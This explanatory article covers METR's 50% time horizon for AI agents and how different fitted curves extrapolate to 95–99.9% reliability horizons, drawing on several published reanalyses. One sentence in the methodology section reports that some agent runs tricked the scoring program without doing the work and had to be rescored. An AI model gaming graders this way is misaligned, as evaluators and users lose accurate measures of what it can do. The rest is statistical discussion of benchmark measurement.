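# Predicting the Tail Reliability of AI Systems from Their Median Performance

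## What are a success curve, a time horizon and a tail?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and use the results to choose its next step. Researchers usually rate agents by counting how many tasks they complete in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. But a benchmark score has no natural unit, and the best agents tend to solve nearly everything in a benchmark within a few years. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research group that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a measure meant to last longer. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled human needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the best available horizon had doubled about every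 seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, a little over four months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

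Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll cares about success rates of 99% or more. Figures for that level usually come from a curve whose shape mostly reflects the middle of the data. How much to trust these figures depends first on what goes into the curve.

### From human times to a curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

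A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three people take 10, 20 and 80 minutes, the ordinary average is 37 minutes but the geometric mean is 25, because the slow person affects it less. METR's David Rein defended this choice in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, saying that some people take many times longer than others and METR did not want them to dominate the estimate. METR excludes failed attempts, which removes nearly half of the data on the two sets with the longer tasks, where only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

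In the 2025 paper, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. METR now launches six runs per task, according to its web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have a clear right answer. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a passing threshold based on human performance. On its eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

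Finally, METR fits a success curve for each agent. This is a falling S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, so doubling the length from one minute to two counts as much as doubling it from four hours to eight. Because many tasks are closely related, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size to keep large families from dominating the fit. Sixteen variants of one problem then count as much as four unrelated tasks.

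The fit treats every task length as exact, even though these lengths are often based on only a few people's times. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### What the tasks are

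The current public version of the task collection dates from January 2026, when METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of the same data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 79 families among the 228 tasks.

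The tasks come from three sources. The shortest are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. A broader set, HCAST, has tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One is to repair a faulty input file in a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and another is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The third source, RE-Bench, consists of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. In one of them, the agent has to unscramble a neural network's internal representations of words.

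The data are weaker at both ends of this range than in the middle. At the long end, 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them; the other lengths are estimates. Rein recalled one such task, which requires breaking a modified version of an old cryptographic function. The short end has plenty of tasks, but they differ in kind from the longer ones. A question about file names tests a small piece of knowledge, whereas a nine-minute repair requires an agent to investigate, try something and check whether it worked. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where one kind of task gives way to the other. The jump matters for studying very high reliability, because the tasks that agents almost never fail are largely the short, single-step ones.

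### One agent's curve

The example here is OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025. Newer agents have longer horizons, but the same definitions apply to them.

The success curve *p*(*t*) is the probability that the agent succeeds, in a single run, at a task of length *t*. It averages over tasks as well as runs, so a value of 50% can mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the curve falls steadily with length and define the time horizon at level *q* as the length at which *p*(*t*) equals *q*. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Tasks therefore had to be about five and a half times shorter for its success rate to rise from 50%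 to 80%. This ratio is typical of the agents in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Both numbers are imprecise. When METR re-estimated GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, the 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The older pair of figures is still the more useful illustration because both come from the same tasks.

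The 99% horizon is the task length at which GPT-5 would fail once in a hundred attempts. METR doesn't publish it. It must be below 25 minutes, because the success rate falls as tasks get longer, but ten minutes and ten seconds would both be consistent with the two published numbers.

That unknown stretch is the reliability tail, the short-task end of the curve where success is about 95% or higher. The long-task tail is the other end, where success is about 20% or lower. GPT-5's long-task tail begins somewhere well beyond 2 hours 17 minutes, towards the region where most task lengths are estimates.

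The *hazard* also helps in thinking about both ends. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients or machines last, it is the rate of failure at a given moment among those that have not failed yet. For an agent, it is the rate of failing at a given point in a task, given no failure so far, or −*p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) in symbols. GPT-5's two horizons give a rough estimate. Its success rate falls from 100% to 80% over the first 25 minutes of task length, an average hazard of about 0.9% per minute. It then falls from 80% to 50% over the next 112 minutes, an average of about 0.4% per minute, which is less than half the earlier rate.

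The minutes here are minutes of human work, and METR compared tasks of different lengths rather than recording when GPT-5 failed within a task. Both horizons also come from one fitted curve, so some of the decline in the hazard may result from METR's choice of curve. Someone who knows only the 50% horizon could work out the whole success curve, including its tails, if the hazard were the same at every point in every task, but if the hazard changes during a task, they have to guess how.

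### What a horizon does not measure

In a list of clarifications that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an agent can work alone for two hours. The agent's own working time is usually much shorter, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent could also run for a whole day and accomplish nothing that would take a person more than ten minutes.

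METR's tasks are self-contained, so the human in the definition is a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A two-hour task takes that person two hours, but may take someone who knows the project far less. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

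The figures are also for software work. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen and clicking through it.

### Why METR reports the middle

A horizon can be measured most precisely where the success curve is steep. Around 50%, a modest change in task length clearly changes how often the agent succeeds, so a small error in the measured success rate barely moves the horizon. Near the top, the curve is almost flat. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits, the slope at 99% is about one twenty-fifth of the slope at 50%, so a small error in the success rate moves the horizon about 25 times as far on the logarithmic scale. For the same number of independent runs, the random scatter in a success rate near 99% is about a fifth of what it is at 50%. The smaller scatter makes up for some of the lost precision, but it doesn't reduce the error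 from a task with a faulty scoring program, which lowers the measured success rate by the same number of points anywhere on the curve.

METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. An accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. It would also depend much more on the choice of method and on any undetected broken tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already concluded in 2025 that their data could not support a confident estimate even at 95%.

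METR's choice of 50% reflects what it can measure, but many users need higher reliability. For them, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can be given every task shorter than two hours. An agent that gets 1,000 tasks at its 50% horizon will fail about 500 of them. At its 80% horizon it will fail about 200, and at its 99% horizon about ten. Whether 200 failures are tolerable depends largely on how much work it takes to find them. A programmer whose tests catch every mistake can simply run the agent again. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, the agent saves labour only if people can leave most of its output unchecked. Kwa makes this point about tasks that are both critical and hard to verify, some of which need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

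The long-task tail mainly interests forecasters and people who assess the risks of AI. An agent that completes one month-long project in five may already do a lot of good or harm if attempts are cheap and successes are easy to recognise.

METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow the same trend as the ones it reports, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the 2025 data. This is some evidence about growth, but weaker than two separate measurements would be. Kwa concedes that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom independently, and better results on an agent's hardest tasks can lower its 80% horizon. A shared growth rate also doesn't determine how long the higher-reliability horizons are. The 99% horizon could grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon whether GPT-5's is ten minutes or ten seconds. The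 published numbers can establish the 99% horizon only if the middle of a success curve is enough to determine its ends.

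## How does a curve fitted to the middle produce a number for the tails?

Once researchers choose a formula for the success curve, fitting it to the middle also determines its values in the tails. They can then solve for the task length at which success equals 99% without collecting new data, just as METR reads its 50% and 80% horizons off its fitted curve. But the answer depends heavily on the formula they choose.

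### Solving for the horizon

In the formulas below, *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *p* is the probability of success.

The exponential curve assumes a constant hazard. An agent with an even chance of getting through *h* hours of work then has one chance in four of getting through 2*h* and one in eight of getting through 3*h*. In general:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*), so *t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

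Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this curve for agents and compared *h* to the half-life of a radioactive isotope. The value of *h* determines the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times *h*, the 90% horizon about 1/7 of *h*, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. At high reliability, each extra nine makes the horizon about ten times shorter, because the failure rate on short tasks is almost proportional to their length.

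The Weibull curve lets the hazard rise or fall. It has a shape parameter κ, which acts as a power on the task length:

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^κ), so *t* = *h* × (ln(*p*) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

Statisticians usually write this curve as exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), as Zhao (2026) does in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The scale *s* is the length at which success has fallen to 37%, and the curve can be stated in terms of *h* instead without changing anything else. Setting κ to 1 gives the exponential. With κ below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and the horizon for any success rate above 50% is shorter than the exponential gives for the same *h*. At κ = 0.5, for example, the 99% horizon is about *h*/4,760, compared with *h*/69 for the exponential.

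METR's log-logistic curve is easiest to understand through odds. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of success of 4 to 1, and at 99% the odds are 99 to 1. The curve makes these odds fall as a power of task length:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β, so *t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β)

At *t* = *h* the odds of success are even, whatever β is. With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. The formula gives the same S-curve in the logarithm of task length that METR obtains from logistic regression. A published slope may need converting before it goes into the formula. METR's code measures length in doublings, so its slopes have to be divided by ln 2, or 0.693. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton made this conversion for 14 AI agents in METR's 2025 data and got slopes between 0.71 and 1.13.

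Two further curves differ from the log-logistic mainly at the top. METR tried both in a research note of March 2026. One replaces the logistic S-curve with a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails:

*p* = 1/2 + arctan(β × ln(*h*/*t*))/π, so *t* = *h* × exp(−tan(π(*p* − 1/2))/β)

The arctangent levels off very slowly, so an agent with this curve still fails a noticeable share of even very short tasks. The other variant multiplies the log-logistic curve by a reliability ceiling *c*, which METR set at 0.995. The horizon at success rate *p* is then the original curve's horizon at *p*/*c*. If *p* is equal to *c* or higher, there is no horizon, because no task is short enough for the agent to reach that success rate.

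### One agent, five curves

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. These numbers are invented, but their ratio of five is typical of METR's agents.

For the log-logistic curve, the odds at 80% are 4 to 1, so β must satisfy (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/5. That gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and 99^(1/β) is about 207, so the horizon is 600 minutes divided by 207, or 2.9 minutes. At 99.9%, the divisor is about 3,040 and the horizon is 12 seconds.

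For the Weibull curve, ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.322, and solving 0.322^(1/κ) = 1/5 gives a κ of about 0.70. The same steps then give a divisor of about 408 and a horizon of 1.5 minutes at 99%, and a divisor of about 10,800 and a horizon of 3 seconds at 99.9%.

The exponential curve cannot match both the agent's 50% horizon of 10 hours and its 80% horizon of 2 hours. Fitted to the first, it gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes. Fitted to the second, it gives a 50% horizon of 6 hours 13 minutes. The curve assumes a constant hazard, but the agent's hazard averages 11% per hour over the first two hours of task length and about 6% per hour over the next eight. The same problem arises for most of METR's agents, because the exponential fixes the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at 3.1, while Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six.

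With a 99.5% ceiling and the other parameters adjusted to keep both starting points, the 99% horizon is 1.4 minutes. A 99% standard allows one failure in a hundred, and the ceiling alone accounts for half of that. No 99.9% horizon exists. The 99% horizon is very sensitive to the ceiling. It would be 14 seconds with a 99.1% ceiling, and it would not exist with a 99% ceiling.

The Cauchy curve gives the strangest numbers. It passes through the same two points, with a β of about 0.86, but it implies that the agent fails 3.5% of tasks that take a person one second. Its 99% horizon is a few trillionths of a second, so under this curve the agent effectively never reaches 99% reliability.

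| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (matches the 50% horizon only) | 3 h 13 min | 44 min | 8.7 min | 52 s |
| Log-logistic | 2 h | 20 min | 2.9 min | 12 s |
| Weibull | 2 h | 15 min | 1.5 min | 3 s |
| Log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 2 h | 18 min | 1.4 min | none |
| Cauchy | 2 h | 22 s | practically zero | practically zero |

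For tasks of 2 to 10 hours, where most of the information is, the success rates given by the log-logistic and the Weibull never differ by as much as one percentage point. On a one-minute task the gap is even smaller, 99.6% against 99.2%, but one curve's failure rate is nearly twice the other's. This matters for a 99% horizon because it depends on the failure rate, which can differ by a large factor between curves with nearly equal success rates.

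The same formulas can estimate GPT-5's 99% horizon from its published horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. The log-logistic curve gives 29 seconds and the Weibull gives 14. Both are well below the two minutes that the exponential would give from the 50% horizon alone. But METR's tasks at those lengths are single-step questions, so neither estimate is a safe guide to how much real engineering work a user could hand over at 99% reliability.

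The gaps look smaller when expressed as waiting times. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 131-day doubling time in METR's January 2026 revision, the exponential curve implies a wait of 2.2 years. For the agent in the example, the wait would be 2.8 years on the log-logistic curve and 3.1 on the Weibull. A factor of two in the 99% horizon corresponds to one doubling, or about four months. This calculation assumes that high-reliability horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizon, which nobody has measured.

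### Why results on hard tasks move the easy end

The log-logistic curve has two adjustable numbers. Changing *h* slides the whole curve along the time axis, and changing β makes it steeper or flatter around *h*. There is no third number that would move the top of the curve and leave the rest alone. This becomes clear if one eliminates β and writes the 99% horizon in terms of the two horizons that METR publishes:

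99% horizon = *h* × (80% horizon / *h*)^3.31

On the log-logistic curve, the exponent is ln 99 / ln 4, or about 3.32, for the 99% horizon and 4.98 for the 99.9% horizon. On the Weibull curve, the exponents are 3.74 and 5.77, respectively. If the 50% horizon is right but the 80% horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the 99% horizon is wrong by a factor of ten on the log-logistic curve and 13 on the Weibull. At 99.9%, the factors are 32 and 55. An error of that size in the 80% horizon is plausible. In METR's March 2026 note, reasonable changes of method alone moved the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about a factor of two.

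The slope can therefore matter more than the 50% horizon for comparing two agents at high reliability. In Zhao's refit of METR's enlarged task suite, the 50% horizon is 241 minutes for GPT-5 and 218 minutes for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5's curve is flatter, with a β of 0.79 against 1.01. Putting these values into the formula gives a 99% horizon of 44 seconds for GPT-5 and 2.3 minutes, about three times as long, for Gemini 3 Pro. I would not rank the two agents on this basis, because Zhao gives no margin of error for the slopes, and a modest error in either could reverse the order.

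The fit estimates *h* and β together, so data from one end of the curve also affect the other end. Better results on hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon, as Kwa conceded in METR's clarifications.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 2-hour, 10-hour and 50-hour tasks, and the agent from the example completes 80%, 50% and 20% of them, respectively. The log-logistic curve with *h* = 10 hours and β = 0.86 passes through all three points exactly. A new version of the agent gets the same scores on the 2-hour and 10-hour tasks but completes 35% of the 50-hour tasks. No log-logistic curve passes through all three new points, so the best fit predicts success rates of 77%, 56% and 32%. This curve is flatter, with β = 0.61. The 50% horizon rises from 10 hours to 14.6, but the 80% horizon drops from 2 hours to 1.5, and the 99% horizon drops from 2.9 minutes to 28 seconds. The benchmark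 has no tasks shorter than two hours, and the new version is no worse at any length tested. Its 99% horizon falls sixfold only because it does better on the 50-hour tasks.

The influence also runs the other way, since unexpected failures on very short tasks flatten the curve and can lengthen the 50% horizon.

One response is to give every agent the same slope, as Nguyen and Fithian do in the simplest of their models. Noise in one agent's results on hard tasks then has much less effect on its own tail. But a shared slope also fixes the ratio between an agent's horizons at any two success rates. If β is 0.86 for everyone, then every agent's 99% horizon is 1/207 of its 50% horizon, so the two double at the same rate and a chart of 99% horizons adds no information to the 50% chart.

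The opposite response is to use a more flexible curve. Kwa would prefer a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, constrained so that success never rises with task length. METR had not adopted one, partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand and partly because it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. It also runs about 300,000 fits to compute its margins of error, so a slower method would add a lot of computing time.

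Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline, with one shape shared by all agents, and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. The tail in the example lies in this range, where the log-logistic curve has the agent's failure rate rising tenfold, from 0.7% to 7%. If the tasks are about equally hard, the failure rate should hardly change. When a curve is that flat, a tiny change in its height can move the point where it crosses 99% success from one end of the flat stretch to the other. A spline doesn't force the middle of the curve to determine the ends, but it needs good data at the ends instead.

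### When the curves share only a median

The log-logistic and Weibull curves in the example differ by a factor of two at 99% and 3.6 at 99.9%. Much larger gaps appear in the literature. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

The difference depends on what the curves have in common. Suppose they share only a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and each has a typical shape. For the Weibull, κ = 0.6 is close to the fitted values that Ord describes. For the log-logistic, β = 1 is a natural choice because it reduces the formula to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). Hilton derives this value from a simple contest in which the agent and the task each draw random numbers, and the side with the highest number wins.

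| | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 31 min | 1.7 |
| 99% horizon | 6.1 min | 31 s | 12 |
| 99.9% horizon | 36 s | 0.7 s | 54 |

The twelvefold gap at 99% is the product of two factors. The curves' 80% horizons differ by a factor of 1.7, which extrapolation magnifies to 5.3. Only the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from the difference between the two families. At 99.9%, the difference at 80% accounts for a factor of 12 and the choice of family for 4.4.

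Most of the disagreement in this example comes from a part of the curve that METR can measure, and the same must be true of Ord's factor of twenty. When the 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, log-logistic and Weibull curves that agree on both horizons can differ at 99% by only a factor of about two. A factor of twenty requires the fitted curves to also disagree about the 50% or the 80% horizon. If they disagree only about the 80% horizon, they must differ there by roughly a factor of two. Better data on success rates around 80% could therefore narrow the gap considerably, though a factor of two would remain at 99%, and more at 99.9%.

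### The other end of the curve

With a median of 10 hours, the exponential curve gives the longest 99% horizon of the three curves, 8.7 minutes, but by far the lowest success rates on very long tasks.

| Task length | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 hours | practically zero | 0.0017% | 1.0% |

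Ord describes this trade-off for the Weibull family. With the 50% horizon fixed, a lower κ flattens the curve, which means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones.

The log-logistic predicts a higher success rate than the Weibull on both very short and very long tasks. The Weibull is ahead only between 10 hours and about 44 hours, by less than two percentage points. The log-logistic is higher on very long tasks because its success rate with β = 1 falls about tenfold each time the length grows tenfold, while the Weibull rate falls by a larger factor each time, since its power of *t* is in the exponent.

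Two curves can agree on the 80% horizon and still give very different success rates on very long tasks. The pair from the first example, with β = 0.86 and κ = 0.70, have the same 50% and 80% horizons, and their 99% horizons differ only twofold. But on a 1,000-hour task, about six months of full-time work, the log-logistic curve gives a success rate of 1.9%, or one success in 54 attempts, while the Weibull curve gives one in 51 million.

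## Does the evidence favour one curve over another?

Since 2025, several researchers have fitted competing curves to METR's data. Their results count against the exponential curve as a description of METR's tasks and favour giving every agent the same slope. They don't establish whether the log-logistic or the Weibull fits better, although the two can imply very different tails.

### The constant hazard

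Ord made the case for the exponential in May 2025. METR had published charts of success rates by task length for six agents, with a log-logistic curve fitted to each. Ord added exponential curves and compared the fits by eye. The exponential looked better for some agents, worse for others and about equally good overall. Because the exponential has one adjustable parameter rather than two, Ord considered it much more likely before looking at the data. He called for a formal statistical comparison.

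Ord did make one numerical check. Under the exponential, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord regarded the difference as within the margin of error. That was fair for one agent, but the ratios for later agents are also below 0.32, most of them by a wider margin. Zhao's slopes for ten leading agents on METR's enlarged suite give ratios between 0.10 and 0.25, with Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest.

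Human success rates depart even further from the exponential. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate predicts 0.4%. Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours. People therefore beat the prediction by a factor of about 50, rather than the factor of three implied by Ord's figure.

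Gus Hamilton made the formal comparison in January 2026 by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. Ord pointed out that a better fit alone would prove little, since the exponential is one case of the Weibull. But he gave up the constant hazard assumption in February 2026 because κ was below 1 for every agent, by a statistically significant margin each time. Zhao summarises Hamilton's κ values as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents and near 0.37 for people. However, the finding concerns the success curve across tasks. It doesn't show that an agent's hazard falls as it works through a single task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

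Ord describes the agents' κ values as clustering around 0.6. An agent's 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon if its κ is 0.6, and about 1/110 if its κ is 0.9. Estimates for single agents may be too noisy to tell which value is right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only average results at 80%, and Ord expected an unusually low κ to explain the discrepancy. He was puzzled to find that its κ was similar to other agents'.

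The exponential has done better on other kinds of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) draws on 10,664 runs in which the experimenters varied the task's length. Geometric decay, the step-by-step version of the exponential, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then collapsed. But the only alternatives tested were a straight line and a threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how the exponential would fare against a Weibull or a log-logistic.

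Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential on 50 problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They grouped the problems into bins by how long the fastest people took to solve them. For the 22 AI configurations with the best coverage, the exponential had a median R² of 0.92 across the bins. They call this moderate support. But binning removes much of the noise, and many falling curves would fit the binned data well.

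Both sets of tasks are more uniform than METR's, which range from questions about file names to machine learning research. The exponential could therefore fit one kind of task but not a mixture of kinds.

### Log-logistic against Weibull

Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve, and neither was clearly better. He used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable number. Both curves have two adjustable numbers, so only the fit affects the comparison. The Weibull scored better for seven agents and the log-logistic for the other seven. When he fitted all agents together, the log-logistic scored slightly better.

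Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing any data. This is a weak reason, since both curves have simple derivations. Hilton derived the log-logistic with β = 1 from a contest between agent and task. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can also come from tasks with constant hazards that vary from task to task. The same is true of a Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. The two curves then differ only in how the hazards are distributed across tasks, and neither distribution is obviously more natural.

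Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, so 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Most of his twentyfold gap must come from the middle of the curve rather than the formula, so a comparison that also covers the slope is more informative.

### One slope for every agent

METR's standard fit gives each agent its own slope. Until 3 March 2026 it also included a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too flat. METR considered the penalty a mistake, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. In the note METR published later that month, the statistician Alexander Barry tried pulling each agent's slope towards the average slope instead. The harder he pulled, the better the curves predicted results outside the data he had fitted, and the strongest possible pull would give every agent the same slope.

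Barry compared about a dozen fits. Some changed the formula to a Weibull, a Cauchy curve or a log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling. Others kept a formula but minimised squared error, which reduces the influence of predictions close to 0% or 100%. Four used no formula and smoothed the observed success rates in different ways.

To test a fit, he removed one agent's runs on one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the agent's remaining runs and predicted the removed ones. He repeated this for every family and every agent. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the data would often still have included a closely related task.

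The log-logistic with a shared slope predicted best on both squared error and the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The ordinary log-logistic, the version with a ceiling, the Weibull and one of the smoothing methods did almost as well.

These fits have nearly equal scores but give quite different horizons. Barry used Claude Opus 4.6 as his main example because it was the strongest agent and had the fewest tasks beyond its horizon to constrain its curve. The choice of fit changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The table gives approximate values for four of the fits, derived from the noise-corrected horizons in METR's note. The last two columns show each curve extended to short tasks using the formulas given earlier.

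| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon | Implied failure rate on a one-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 20 s | 2.0% |
| Log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 1 h 17 min | 10 s | 2.0% |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 8 s | 2.8% |
| Log-logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 2 min | 0.5% |

The shared slope gives the shortest 50% horizon and by far the longest 99% horizon. Switching from the log-logistic to the Weibull changes the 99% horizon by a factor of about 2.5, while switching from Opus 4.6's own slope to the shared one changes it by a factor of six. The slope therefore matters more than the formula for this agent, and the evidence is also clearer on which slope to use than on which formula.

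Zhao's fits suggest why an agent's own slope predicts poorly. On METR's older task suite, GPT-5 has a β of 1.11 and a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, which together imply a 99% horizon of 1.9 minutes. On the enlarged suite, the 50% horizon doubles but the 99% horizon falls to the 44 seconds calculated earlier, and only the tasks and the runs changed. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 show the same pattern less strongly.

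A shared slope avoids these swings. Its success in Barry's test shows that the real differences between agents' slopes are small compared with the error in estimating them from 228 tasks, not that all agents have the same slope. If one agent had an unusually flat curve, the shared slope would overstate its reliability on short tasks, but this error would barely worsen the overall score.

Barry considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks, often extend a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative fits stayed inside them. When he removed the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger change than any reasonable alternative curve produced.

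### A shape taken from the data

All the formulas so far assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 by using one spline, shared by all 26 agents in their data, to convert human time into difficulty for AI. In their model, agents differ only in ability, which moves an agent's whole success curve up or down. Barry had earlier tried a separate spline for each agent, but this did no better than the shared slope.

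Their second model adds a separate difficulty for each task. The spline sets the average difficulty for tasks of a given length, and individual tasks and task families can be easier or harder than that. The model gets a success curve by averaging over easy and hard tasks of the same length. Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, so the model gives eight runs of a task less weight than eight independent observations.

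They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two for the success curve as a whole and one each for the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each score with three different weightings of large families, for 12 measures in total. Both of their models beat the shared-slope log-logistic on all 12, and the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11. The 12 measures are far from independent because they come from the same runs, but two different test procedures now favour shared slopes over separate ones.

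Most of the improvement came from the middle of the ability range. Six agents there have 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, within the spline's flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. A log-logistic curve has to fall steadily through this stretch, so it misses their results on both sides. The new models moved the 50% horizons of some of these agents outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Under these models, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes also took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

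The three success curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, whose 99% horizons matter most to users, and the spline adds little evidence about which tail is right for them. A strong agent rarely fails a one-minute task, so its results contain little information about how difficulty varies among very short tasks. Weaker agents fail these tasks often, so their results largely determine the spline's shape there. The model then applies that shape to the strong agent, assuming that the gap in ability is the same at every task length. It therefore extrapolates from weak agents to strong ones instead of from long tasks to short ones. Scores for the whole suite hardly test the assumption of a constant gap.

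Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published 50% horizons track their estimates of ability almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 after rescaling. The horizons from their own spline match METR's less closely. A log-logistic horizon therefore behaves more like a summary of results on the whole suite than a measurement of the task length at which success falls to 50%. An 80% horizon from that curve likewise isn't a direct measurement of the length at which success falls to 80%.

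Other reanalyses disagree about the 80% horizon much more than Barry's fits do. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss used a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. His model puts the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, against METR's 15. Barry replied that a similar model he had built for the same suite of tasks gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading agents. He suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss counted the errors in those times as differences in difficulty, whereas Barry handled these tasks separately.

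### Why a good overall fit says little about the tails

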